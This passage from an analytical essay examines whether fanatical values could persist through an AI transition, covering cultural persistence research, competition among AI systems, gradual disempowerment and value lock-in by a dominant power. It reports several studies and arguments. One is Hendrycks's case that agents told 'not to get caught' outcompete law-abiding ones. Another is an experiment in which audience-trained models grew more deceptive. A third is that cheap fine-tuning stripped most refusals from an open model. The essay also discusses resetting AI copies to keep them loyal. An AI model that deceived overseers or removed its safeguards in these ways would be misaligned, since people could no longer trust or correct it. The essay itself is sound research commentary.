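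The link between medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote had weakened by 1930, and by 1933 the party did no better in towns with a medieval pogrom than in others. The Nazis had toned down their antisemitism after 1928 and were winning protest voters everywhere. Old hatred may have affected how neighbours behaved under Nazi rule, but it doesn't explain how the Nazis won power. A fanatical movement can capture a state within a few years by exploiting a depression, whatever most of its voters' ancestors believed.

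### What a regime leaves behind

Germany also shows how quickly a government can change attitudes. East Germans lived under a communist government for 45 years while West Germans lived under a capitalist democracy, and in 1990 both came under the same laws. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that East Germans then wanted more redistribution and state intervention than West Germans, even after allowing for their economic interests. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. NBER's summary of the work, *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, mentions the teaching of communist virtues in schools as one possible cause.

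The survey behind this work asked who should provide for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people who need care. In 1997 East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to say the state should. The gap had narrowed noticeably by 2002, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would close within one to two generations.

That now looks too quick. When the survey repeated the question in 2017, the gap had narrowed significantly since 2002 only on support for the unemployed. At the pace of those 15 years, opinions on support for the sick would take roughly another century to converge, and opinions on support for people who need care about two centuries. Children born after reunification to eastern parents still favour state support more than children of western parents do, wherever they live now. Some of the convergence came from West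 Germans moving towards the eastern view, even though the West had won the Cold War.

The comparison is imperfect because East and West Germany already differed somewhat before the division, and many people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up. Still, the stronger effect among people who lived longer under communism is hard to explain unless the regime itself changed them. A wish for generous welfare is easy to keep in a democracy, but it is much less certain that people would have kept believing in the party's right to rule, which is closer to the doctrines that matter for fanaticism.

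### Stable surroundings and respect for tradition

Giuliano and Nunn (2020), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, draw on evolutionary anthropology to explain why people would keep their parents' ways. Copying your parents works well if your world is like theirs, and badly if it has changed.

Suppose a farming family can find the best sowing date by experiment, losing a tenth of its harvest, or copy the date its parents used. Copying loses nothing if the climate has stayed the same since the parents' time, and half the harvest if it has shifted. On average, copying is better when the chance of a shift is below one in five. Where the climate is that stable, families that respect tradition do better, and respect for tradition spreads.

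To test the idea, Giuliano and Nunn measured how much the climate varied between 20-year generations from 500 to 1900. They found that people whose ancestors lived with more variation attach less importance to tradition today. This would be valuable evidence about when culture lasts, but the result is shaky. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, compared Giuliano and Nunn's description of their methods with their code and found several major inconsistencies. A published correction deals with some of them, but the rest affect a substantial portion of the observations. Once the code matches the text, the relationship between climate variation and tradition is less clear-cut.

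The theory also fits traditions better when people can see them fail. A family will notice if a change in the climate makes its usual sowing date fail, but the same change gives nobody a reason to stop hating people who no longer live in the town.

### Spatial noise

A broader criticism applies to nearly all research that links places today to their distant past. Two things can follow the same geographic pattern without one causing the other. In Italy, olive groves and unemployment both become more common towards the south, so a comparison of provinces would find a strong link between them even though olive groves don't cause unemployment. Neighbouring places also resemble each other. Ten villages in one valley may share an old feud and a political party because their people have always married and traded with each other, so the villages are closer to one piece of evidence than ten.

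Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how badly this can mislead. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each one two unrelated characteristics that varied smoothly from place to place. They then tested for a link with a common method that ignores geography. Researchers usually judge a link by its t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. With independent data, the t-statistic exceeds 2 by chance in about 5 per cent of tests. In these simulations it exceeded 2 in 38 per cent of tests and 4 in 8 per cent.

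In *Understanding Persistence*, Morgan Kelly examined 25 well-known studies and found that simple checks for geographical trends typically cut the size of the effects by more than half. Conley and Kelly later went further with 30 studies. They added a flexible surface to each analysis to absorb broad geographical patterns, then grouped the places into a few large blocks, usually four, and treated only the blocks as roughly independent. Only two of the 30 results stayed significant at the 5 per cent level, one about the Spanish Inquisition and one about folklore.

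The finding on German pogroms held up better than most. Its original p-value was 0.012, meaning that chance alone would produce a link at least that strong about 1.2 per cent of the time. Simple controls for latitude and longitude did not change it, probably because pogrom towns and spared towns often lay side by side. Under the stricter method, it rose to 0.07. The p-value for Giuliano and Nunn's result rose from 0.011 to 0.28 with simple controls, and to 0.07 with the stricter method.

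A p-value of 0.07 does not rule out an effect. Four blocks are very few observations, so a real effect can easily fail the test. Conley and Kelly stress that the effects may be as large as their supporters think, and that the data can't settle the matter. Voth had replied to earlier criticism in *Persistence* in 2020, accepting that researchers sometimes credit the wrong cause or try many analyses until one looks significant. He still concludes that persistence is real and that research should turn to the conditions under which it breaks down. Voth has his own findings to defend, but the study of the pogroms has an advantage over many others because it links the same kind of behaviour in the same towns and finds traces in between. For example, anti-Jewish riots broke out in 1819 in 6 per cent of the towns with a medieval pogrom and 1 per cent of the others. It is reasonable to think that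 some of the hatred lasted, though how much is far less certain.

### Hanson on cultural drift

Selection and inheritance may both influence modern values less than either camp assumes. Hanson thinks today's culture drifts, meaning it keeps changing but faces too little selection to remove harmful changes.

If a thousand villages each treat fevers in their own way, a village that adopts a deadly treatment shrinks, and its neighbours see what happened. If the villages merge into one country that treats fevers one way, a deadly treatment reaches everybody and no healthy neighbour is left for comparison. Hanson thinks something like this has happened to norms about family, work and status. Cultures have become fewer and more alike, wars and famines rarely destroy them, and activists and the young change norms faster than before. In the terms of the Price equation, the selection term has shrunk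 and the transmission term has grown. His main worry is low birth rates, which almost every rich country now has.

The diagnosis is plausible, but "drift" makes many of the changes sound more aimless than they were. Attitudes to gay people, working women and sex before marriage have changed radically since the 1960s, and people argued about all of them. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill names reason, reflection and empathy as the most important means of improving moral views. Hanson replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that he doubts expert deliberation has changed values much so far. He may be right, but the Hanseatic towns suggest that incentives can push a culture in a definite direction, because people who profit from dealing with strangers have a reason to stop hating them.

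Hanson's argument also depends on what counts as harm. He judges norms by whether they help a culture survive, but someone who cares about other things can accept his facts without sharing his alarm. Low birth rates reduce a culture's share of the world's people, for example, but a woman who wanted two children and had two has not made a mistake. Selection may also have slowed rather than stopped, since people still move to richer countries and copy successful ones. A few decades of low fertility are too short a time to tell which has happened.

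In the dispute over AI, drift would weaken the hope that a tolerant culture will last once people have established it, because its norms could change over a century even if nobody attacked them. Fanatical norms would drift too, unless their holders had some way to stop it.

### Which conditions would hold during an AI transition

Inherited attitudes seem to last longest when few outsiders arrive, and AI systems could be the largest inflow of newcomers in history. The industrial cities of the nineteenth century took in workers who had been brought up elsewhere, and the old attitudes weakened. Something similar might happen in a country that uses AI systems built abroad, where millions of people would take advice every day from systems that don't share the local prejudices. A government that builds its own systems can choose the values they are trained to have, so it could add a workforce larger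 than its population without admitting anyone who disagrees.

Old hatreds in Germany did not last longer in mountainous areas, and depending on outsiders seems to have weakened them. AI could reduce that dependence, and it could also make up for the loss of scientists who flee. But a regime would probably still have to buy advanced chips, which would give its suppliers some influence.

Of the conditions that help culture last, stable surroundings are the most likely to fail. If AI changes most jobs within a couple of decades, parents will know little about their children's future working lives, and Giuliano and Nunn's theory implies that children will listen to them less. Practical traditions should weaken most. Beliefs about who deserves to suffer depend less on circumstances. German antisemitism, for example, survived the Reformation, the Thirty Years' War and the start of industrialization.

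AI might make it much easier to teach political values. East Germany needed thousands of teachers who at least pretended to believe what they taught, whereas a government with AI tutors could give every child the same lesson and check how each one responds. But the evidence on schools is mixed. Voigtländer and Voth found no sign that institutions had sustained antisemitism, and children who never attended a communist school still acquired East German attitudes. Families may shape children's values more than schools do, and a state has less control over families.

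Hanson points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal, and that software changes and decays although it never dies. Even if a state could build AI systems that guard its doctrine against such changes, its citizens might stop believing it.

Together, these conditions favour closed societies over open ones. An open society lets in people, ideas and foreign systems, all of which speed up change. A government that shuts these out could slow change in its people's beliefs, and fanatics are more willing than liberals to shut them out.

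But to affect the outcome of the AI transition, attitudes only need to last until competition stops or somebody fixes them in place, not for six centuries. If a difference between two populations halves every 220 years, about 94 per cent of it is left after 20 years. Even the attitudes that 45 years of communism left in East Germans were still easy to detect 27 years after it ended.

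## Experiments and market evidence on competing AI systems

Many of the newcomers that could change a country's political culture will be AI systems, which already compete for users and contracts. If competition is shaping their behaviour, the sceptic has more recent evidence than the examples of cavalry and New Guinea clans. But an AI system's behaviour can also change for reasons that have little to do with selection.

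Suppose a popular tutoring app flatters its pupils. Users may have selected for flattery, if two firms sold tutors, one strict and one flattering, and most families kept the one their children liked, without either tutor changing. Training towards a score may have produced the flattery, if a single firm retrained its tutor every week to get better ratings and flattery raised them, although nobody at the firm had asked for it. Or the flattery may have been designed deliberately, if the founder believed that children need praise and told her engineers to build a tutor that gives it.

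In the Price equation, users' choices count as selection, while training and design count as transmission. What anyone can do about the flattery also depends on its cause. If the founder chose it, she can change her mind, and if it came from training on ratings, the firm can look for a better measure. But if families prefer flattery, a firm that stops flattering loses them to a rival.

### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AI

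In 2023 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection would probably make the most influential AI systems selfish. By "selfish" he means behavior that spreads a system's own kind at the expense of others, regardless of the system's intentions.

Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: members of a population differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Web browsers met all three. Internet Explorer lost its users to faster rivals, and Microsoft later built a browser on the technology behind Google's Chrome. AI systems also meet the conditions, because firms adapt the systems to different jobs, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever works.

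Hendrycks argues that competition favors selfish AI systems because having fewer scruples is an advantage. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, plus some profitable things the first company's won't do. Rivals copy the second company, and managers who have seen no trouble for a year stop checking. Hendrycks concludes that building kinder systems will not prevent this, because other developers will build less kind ones that outcompete them.

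He also applies the argument to ideologies, which can spread even when they harm their followers. Nazism spread quickly among Germans, then led them to start a war in which millions of them died.

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, and they don't determine which variants will win. Wheat and dogs met them, and people bred wheat that keeps its grain on the stalk until harvest and dogs that mostly obey. Similarly, a company that finds its AI agent has been lying to it will replace the agent. Hendrycks anticipates this objection and answers that a system can spread by merely appearing useful. His argument therefore depends heavily on whether people choosing between AI systems can detect bad conduct.

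### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when the people choosing cannot check much of what they read. Two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A third model played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who read two competing messages, commented on them and picked one.

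El and Zou then trained each model on the messages most of the audience had preferred. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another AI system checked the new messages for deception and other harmful content, and human raters checked that system's accuracy. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
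| **Sales:** contests won against the untrained model (%) | 50.5 | 55.9 |
| Pitches that misrepresent the product (%) | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| **Elections:** contests won (%) | 53.0 | 54.9 |
| Statements with disinformation (%) | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Statements with populist rhetoric (%) | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| **Social media:** contests won (%) | 57.5 | 52.4 |
| Posts with disinformation (%) | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
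| Posts that encourage harmful behaviour (%) | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

Harmful content rose in nine of the ten comparisons, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The abstract makes the effects look larger than they are. The 188.6 per cent rise in social media disinformation it reports is for Qwen, whose disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts, while Llama's fell by 29 per cent after the same training. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two results came from different training methods.

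The evidence on sales is the weakest. There were 1,024 test products, so if each model wrote one pitch per product, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to about 13, which could easily be chance. Under the simpler training method they rose by more than half, but Qwen won only 50.1 per cent of its contests, so the extra deception hardly helped it sell. The evidence on election disinformation is more convincing, because disinformation rose by about 13 to 15 statements per thousand for both models under both methods.

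People also preferred the trained Llama's sales descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou ran no such test for elections or social media, and it is unclear from the result whether false claims caused the preference. Real customers can also return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone, whereas the simulated audience never learned what the case was made of.

The increase in populist rhetoric is the finding most relevant to fanaticism. Before training, one campaign statement described the candidate as a defender of the Constitution. After training, it described the candidate as fighting the radical left's assault on the Constitution. Nobody asked for this shift towards "us" against "them". It stops well short of calling opponents evil, and populist rhetoric increased by only two or three statements in a hundred.

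The experiment is a case of training towards a score, since El and Zou changed the models themselves. Political parties could do the same with their own campaign tools. Selection by users would strengthen the effect if voters rewarded those parties, and weaken it if voters or courts punished them.

### Tournaments between models

Selection acts more directly when successful competitors multiply and nobody retrains any of them. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, set up this kind of selection using the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. After every round, the match ends with a fixed probability, which the models were told.

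That probability determines whether cooperation pays. Suppose your opponent cooperates until you defect once, then defects for the rest of the match. If each round has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, a match lasts ten rounds on average. Cooperating throughout earns 30 points, and defecting throughout earns 5 + 9 = 14. At 25 per cent the totals are 12 and 8. At 75 per cent a match lasts only a round and a third, so cooperating earns 4 points and defecting about 5.3. Against this opponent, the two strategies break even at 50 per cent. (The tournaments also capped matches at 30 rounds, which hardly changes these figures.)

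Each of the main tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten simple programs. In each of five phases, everyone played everyone else, and between phases the better scorers gained copies and the worse ones lost them. With the newer models and a 10 per cent chance of ending, the OpenAI model went from two copies to three and Google's Gemini stayed at two. A program that guesses what kind of opponent it faces and plays the best reply did best, finishing with seven copies.

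At 75 per cent, Gemini cooperated on 2 per cent of its moves and grew from 2 copies to 16. The OpenAI model cooperated on 96 per cent and was extinct by the third phase. The only other survivor was a program that defects first and then copies its opponent's last move.

Another tournament began with four copies each of Gemini, the OpenAI model, Anthropic's Claude, the guessing program and a player that moved at random. Each match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after every round, and all three language models cooperated on more than 92 per cent of their moves. Claude, the most forgiving, finished with five copies, while the OpenAI model fell to three. Gemini had dominated when matches were short, but here it did well by cooperating almost as often as the other two language models.

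The same selection rule therefore favored ruthlessness in one setting and let a good deal of trust survive in another, as war did in Choi and Bowles's simulation. The settings differed in how likely the players were to deal with each other again, which in real markets depends partly on laws, contracts and reputations that people create.

The design limits what we can infer about AI systems in general. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, with small models that are now long outdated. They also told the models to maximise their scores, and defecting in very short matches is a sensible way to do that. Gemini's behaviour is therefore better evidence of skill at following the instruction than of a selfish terminal value.

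The tournaments multiply each player type's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, then round to a whole number. A type with two copies has to score about 12 per cent above average to gain a third, because 2 × 1.12² is just over 2.5. In the 25 per cent tournament with newer models, no type gained or lost a copy in five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros treat this as a stable balance between strategies, but rounding would also hide any advantage of a few per cent.

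In actual markets, competitors also respond to one another. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) points out that the more aggressively a system exploits a pattern in other people's behaviour, the faster they change it. If booking agents start making phantom reservations, restaurants overbook and the trick stops working. This would make some selfish strategies profitable only briefly. But adapting can also leave people worse off. The paper cites pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, so shoppers paid more even though each algorithm did what its owner wanted. The paper argues from examples and reports no new experiment, so it remains unclear how often adaptation would weaken selfish systems.

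### What American firms choose

Business spending on AI also provides evidence, though it is less controlled than an experiment. The Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives found that American firms were increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, in a report published in November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the reasons given as low cost, easy customisation and good performance. Airbnb had said publicly that it relied on Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", according to the committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

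According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Chinese models made up 41 per cent of a year's downloads from the leading library of open models. Airbnb's Qwen assistant handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, and the delivery company DoorDash makes significant use of 25 families of Chinese models.

In the most recent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, so a firm that wanted an open model had to accept lower quality to buy American. For the three companies the chairs cited as users of Chinese models, a model's origin mattered less than that difference in quality. This doesn't show that buyers are indifferent to origin, because we can't tell what these companies would do if an American model matched the Chinese ones in quality and price. The chairs also chose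 the three companies as illustrations and did not count firms that had refused to use Chinese models.

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that the closed American models still earn far more money. That may reflect their quality more than their nationality.

Buyers may also see little connection between a model's origin and the job they need it for. Airbnb runs its customised Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States, and a company summarising guest complaints has no obvious reason to care what a model says about Taiwan. But a cheap and capable model can bring other traits with it. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics, a flaw few buyers would test for. Users of the coding tool Cursor could not take origin into account at first, because its flagship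 model's Chinese base became public only after an outside developer identified it.

This kind of bundling lets a neutral or harmful value spread, and here buyers do the selecting. That gives Hendrycks some support, since buyers rewarded price and performance, which they could see, and mostly could not see the systems' other traits.

However, a model can spread without making its creator richer. Bot Mutiny reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. According to the chairs, leading Chinese developers run at heavy losses and stay in business with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The chairs want an American alternative and have reason to stress the threat, but if they are right, the low price that attracted American buyers was partly a political decision, and the market was selecting among options that governments had helped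 to create.

Developers also have trouble preserving their values in open models. The House report describes a test of the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which at first refused about 95 per cent of dangerous requests. Further training, at an estimated cost of $4,400, cut the refusal rate to between 3 and 6 per cent. If a developer builds loyalty to a party into an open model, anyone can likewise try to train it out. Closed models are harder for outsiders to change, so their makers can better preserve their values, including fanatical ones.

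Early choices of AI model could matter if switching were hard. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost at once. Even six months is short compared with the time it takes to change a constitution or a religion. Users can therefore keep switching as prices change, which makes any one developer's values less secure.

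### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that selection by buyers could also weaken people's hold on their institutions. In their scenario, AI systems improve steadily, without a sudden leap or a coup, while firms and governments replace people one task at a time. As AI systems take over work, management, cultural production and administration, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, until the loss is practically irreversible.

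*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that institutions have served people partly because they needed people. A king who starved his peasants had fewer soldiers and collected less tax. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, accepts this point about culture. It argues that cultural evolution has so far stayed within the range that kept people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that AI could remove that limit.

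A famine like Mao's weakens a country that depends on human labour. If machines grew the food, made the weapons and did the policing, a fanatical doctrine could ruin the population without ruining the state. States would still lose ground to rivals through bad strategy, but no longer because their cruelty at home wasted workers.

One objection is that people can hand over decisions without giving up control. Someone who owns shares in a company run entirely by AI can still spend the dividends, and governments can tax the company and pay everyone else. On this view, the danger is that few people might own the systems. Kulveit and colleagues reply that most AI systems will work for firms, states and other organisations, whose interests match those of ordinary people less well than they seem to. Both sides could be partly right. If a few owners keep control, their values matter a great deal,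 as the political camp fears. If nobody keeps control, which organisations grow fastest may matter more than what their founders believed.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out politics. Their account includes many feedback loops, but in his reading all of them make the problem worse, and society slides into catastrophe with almost no opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what happens. Depositors who think a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to take their jobs may organise long before it does. Jedlička therefore expects movements, counter-movements and conflict that could redirect or reverse the trend, and he thinks expecting advanced AI could cause a rupture before the technology arrives.

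He gives no estimate of how strong such resistance would be, and his historical cases are analogies. Still, it is a good objection to any forecast that extends today's adoption curves for decades. The House report is a small example of such resistance, since its chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with few exceptions. If Congress agreed, firms that sell to the government would have to consider a model's origin, however cheap the model was.

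## Whether one dominant power could fix its values

A government can bar a rival's AI models from its own offices, but it still has to keep up with that rival abroad. That pressure would end if one power became strong enough to prevent any threat to its position. Nick Bostrom calls such a power a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order. It could be a conquering state, a world government or an AI system. With only one power left, selection between powers would stop, and the long-run future would depend on what that power wanted and whether its goals stayed the same.

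Bostrom also coined the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The holder might choose not to use it, but *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* calls it implausible that several groups could have such an advantage at different times without using it to entrench themselves. In the closest precedent, the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to rule the world, but it had few bombs at first, so its advantage may never have been decisive.

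### How a growth lead could become dominance

A power could gain this kind of lead without attacking anyone. Suppose it produces 15 per cent of world output and grows by 30 per cent a year because AI runs its factories and laboratories, while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. By the formula from the simple model, it passes half of world output after about six and a half years. To reach 95 per cent, the ratio of its output to everyone else's has to rise from 15/85 to 19, which takes

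$$t=\frac{\ln 19-\ln(15/85)}{0.30-0.03}\approx 17\text{ years}$$

Everyone else would be about two thirds richer by then, so they might never feel robbed. But the leader could match their military spending with less than 1.5 per cent of its own output, even if they spent a quarter of theirs.

The example assumes that the gap in growth rates lasts for 17 years. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson explains why it might widen. Once AI systems and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Larger economies might then grow faster. Suppose two economies that don't trade produce 60 and 40 units and initially grow by 6 and 4 per cent a year, and each one's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. The larger economy has 74 per cent of the total after 12 years and 93 per cent after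 16. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

Countries that trade with each other grow together. If the United States, with about a quarter of world output, cut itself off, the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can safely cut itself off. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

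His main doubt is that the leader has to discover new technology, while everyone else can imitate or steal it. In the example with 15 per cent, suppose the rest of the world learns to grow by 30 per cent too. If that takes ten years, the leader's share stops rising at about 72 per cent. If it takes three, the share stops rising at about 28 per cent.

Davidson expects a lot of copying unless a government works hard to prevent it. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make the most money by selling their systems' advice abroad. A German factory might use that advice to build robots in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that American companies wanted to make. A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks would become rare once AI systems did all the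 research, because no human would know the secrets. The reader thinks even a small nation could pull ahead if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The reader may be right about secrets, but a rival could still buy a robot and take it apart to copy it.

A lead in technology also disappears eventually if there is a limit to what anyone can discover. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its advantage permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output when it became possible to collect the rest might take 90 per cent of it, and would keep that share after others caught up in technology.

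He also thinks it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow the world. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. To overtake that, a company that started with $1 trillion of machines and had nine months before it lost its monopoly on the best AI would have to double its machines every month. The forecasting site Metaculus asked a similar question in *Will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024), and its users' combined estimate was a 7 per cent chance within five years of AGI.

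### Deterrence, sabotage and close rivals

Even a country with 95 per cent of world output might be unable to conquer one with a hundred nuclear missiles. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it brought a very sudden leap in military power and let its owner undermine other countries' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might have cyberweapons that could shut down a rival's infrastructure, but it would still have to fear the rival's missiles, unlike a state with a "strategic monopoly", which could perhaps shoot down every missile.

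Deterrence could fail because states replace their weapons slowly. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the first submarine in America's new Columbia class has been under construction since 2020 and should be finished in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. If AI compressed decades of science into a few years, a rival might learn to find such submarines long before anyone could redesign them. Nobody knows whether that is possible, so a government would be taking a risk by assuming either that it is or that it isn't.

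Rivals might also act before the leader became dominant. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that they could accept the risk of nuclear war to protect their sovereignty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), expect sabotage and possibly missile strikes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that a weaker state might let machines make its launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. In the growth example, the leader passes half of world output more than ten years before it reaches 95 per cent, so rivals would have plenty of warning.

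There may be no clear leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a view on which military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, so better AI would help only as fast as factories could use it. Althaus and colleagues observe in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that several American companies and China are all working towards AGI, and none has a lead that the others couldn't close. Chow (2026) reports in *US AI lead vulnerable to China amid 'structural challenges'* that a University of Hong Kong academic argues China's strengths in energy and industry could erode the American lead. But Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI systems improved very quickly.

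Forecasts lean towards several powers, though not firmly. Althaus and colleagues quote a 74 per cent chance on Metaculus that AI which transforms the world will leave it multipolar, with several independent powers, none able to dominate the rest. That figure has moved a good deal. In October 2024 the 54 people forecasting Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) were evenly split, and by November 2025, with 59 forecasters, the chance of a singleton had fallen to 33 per cent. A tiny play-money market, *There will be only one superintelligence*, stood at 64 per cent in December 2025 for a related outcome, a single AI system becoming more powerful than any government.

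Foreign-policy experts are more confident that no single power will dominate, at least over the next decade. In the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036*, 7 per cent of respondents expected the United States to be the dominant power in 2036, 4 per cent expected China to be, and about nine in ten expected two blocs or several centres of power. A singleton could still emerge after 2036, and these experts may give too little weight to sudden technological change. The Metaculus forecasts suggest a chance of roughly a quarter to a third, but they come from a few dozen people, and the question will not close until 2035.

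### Storing values without error

Dominance would stop rivals from changing a power's values, but those values could still change from within. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make it possible to prevent internal change too. It claims that an institution with uncontested economic and military power could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It does not claim that anyone will build such an institution.

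The institution would first need an accurate record of its values. Writing preserves only a little of what people think, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. An AI system that had spent years discussing hard cases with the founders could answer for them, as could a digital copy of a founder's mind. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the American constitution.

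Computers can keep such a record almost perfectly. Suppose each stored digit has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted before the next check. If the institution keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of error falls to about 0.03 per cent. With five copies it is about 0.001 per cent. Error-correcting codes achieve the same protection with much less extra storage. If the copies are kept in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate campaign could destroy them all.

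A perfect record does not guarantee that the AI systems acting on it will stay loyal. They have to learn about a changing world, and if their values are spread through their habits of thought, as human values seem to be, learning might change those values. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest that the institution regularly reset its systems to an earlier, tested state. For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies of the original, explain the situation to each in a different way, and follow the majority.

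Such a vote protects well against random drift. If each of nine copies has a one in ten chance of drifting, independently of the others, the chance that at least five do is less than one in a thousand. But voting doesn't protect against an argument that persuades every copy. Finnveden and colleagues say that a sufficiently cautious institution could refuse to consider such arguments, and could halt philosophy or even all technological progress to avoid encountering them. Dogmatists would object least to these restrictions.

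The plan also requires AI systems that start out loyal, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem than today's developers do, because it could rely on AI of roughly human ability. It could also ban rival systems, so its own wouldn't have to be the fastest or cheapest. If nobody solves the problem in time, they expect AI systems with other goals to end up in charge. They consider the argument about storage solid and the arguments about loyalty less certain.

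Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that biologists until recently thought of individual bacteria as immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely, so a world of immortals need not be stable. He also doubts that AI systems will keep their values in a separate module that learning never changes. The scheme of Finnveden and colleagues does not need such a module, because it relies on checks by other copies. It would fail if the checkers drifted in the same direction as the systems they checked.

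### Rulers who do not die and citizens made to agree

Many past regimes softened after their founders died. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if he did not age, because most lose power in other ways. A longer life would therefore help a ruler mainly if he were already protected against coups, wars and revolts.

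MacAskill describes how a dictator might fix his regime's values. If Stalin had been able to copy his own mind, or train an AI to imitate it closely, every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could have been Stalin. Without outside interference, such a regime might last indefinitely. But Finnveden and colleagues note that people partly want things for themselves, so each copy would pursue its own happiness and might fight the others over it. An AI system designed to care only about the regime would be safer for the regime than copies of the dictator.

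MacAskill expects that citizens of a dictatorship after AGI would probably support their leader, because the regime would have designed most of them to do so. The regime would then have little need to spy on them. People already alive might alter themselves to make their beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could make his faith unshakeable, and a party member could prove his loyalty by making himself unable to support any other party. Social pressure might push more moderate people to do the same with views their neighbours considered essential.

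None of this has to be ready when a power becomes dominant. MacAskill uses "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which rulers secure their position for a short time and use that time to secure it for longer. A world government might begin with good prospects of lasting 10 years, use those years to develop the means to last another 20, and use those 20 to prepare for the next 40.

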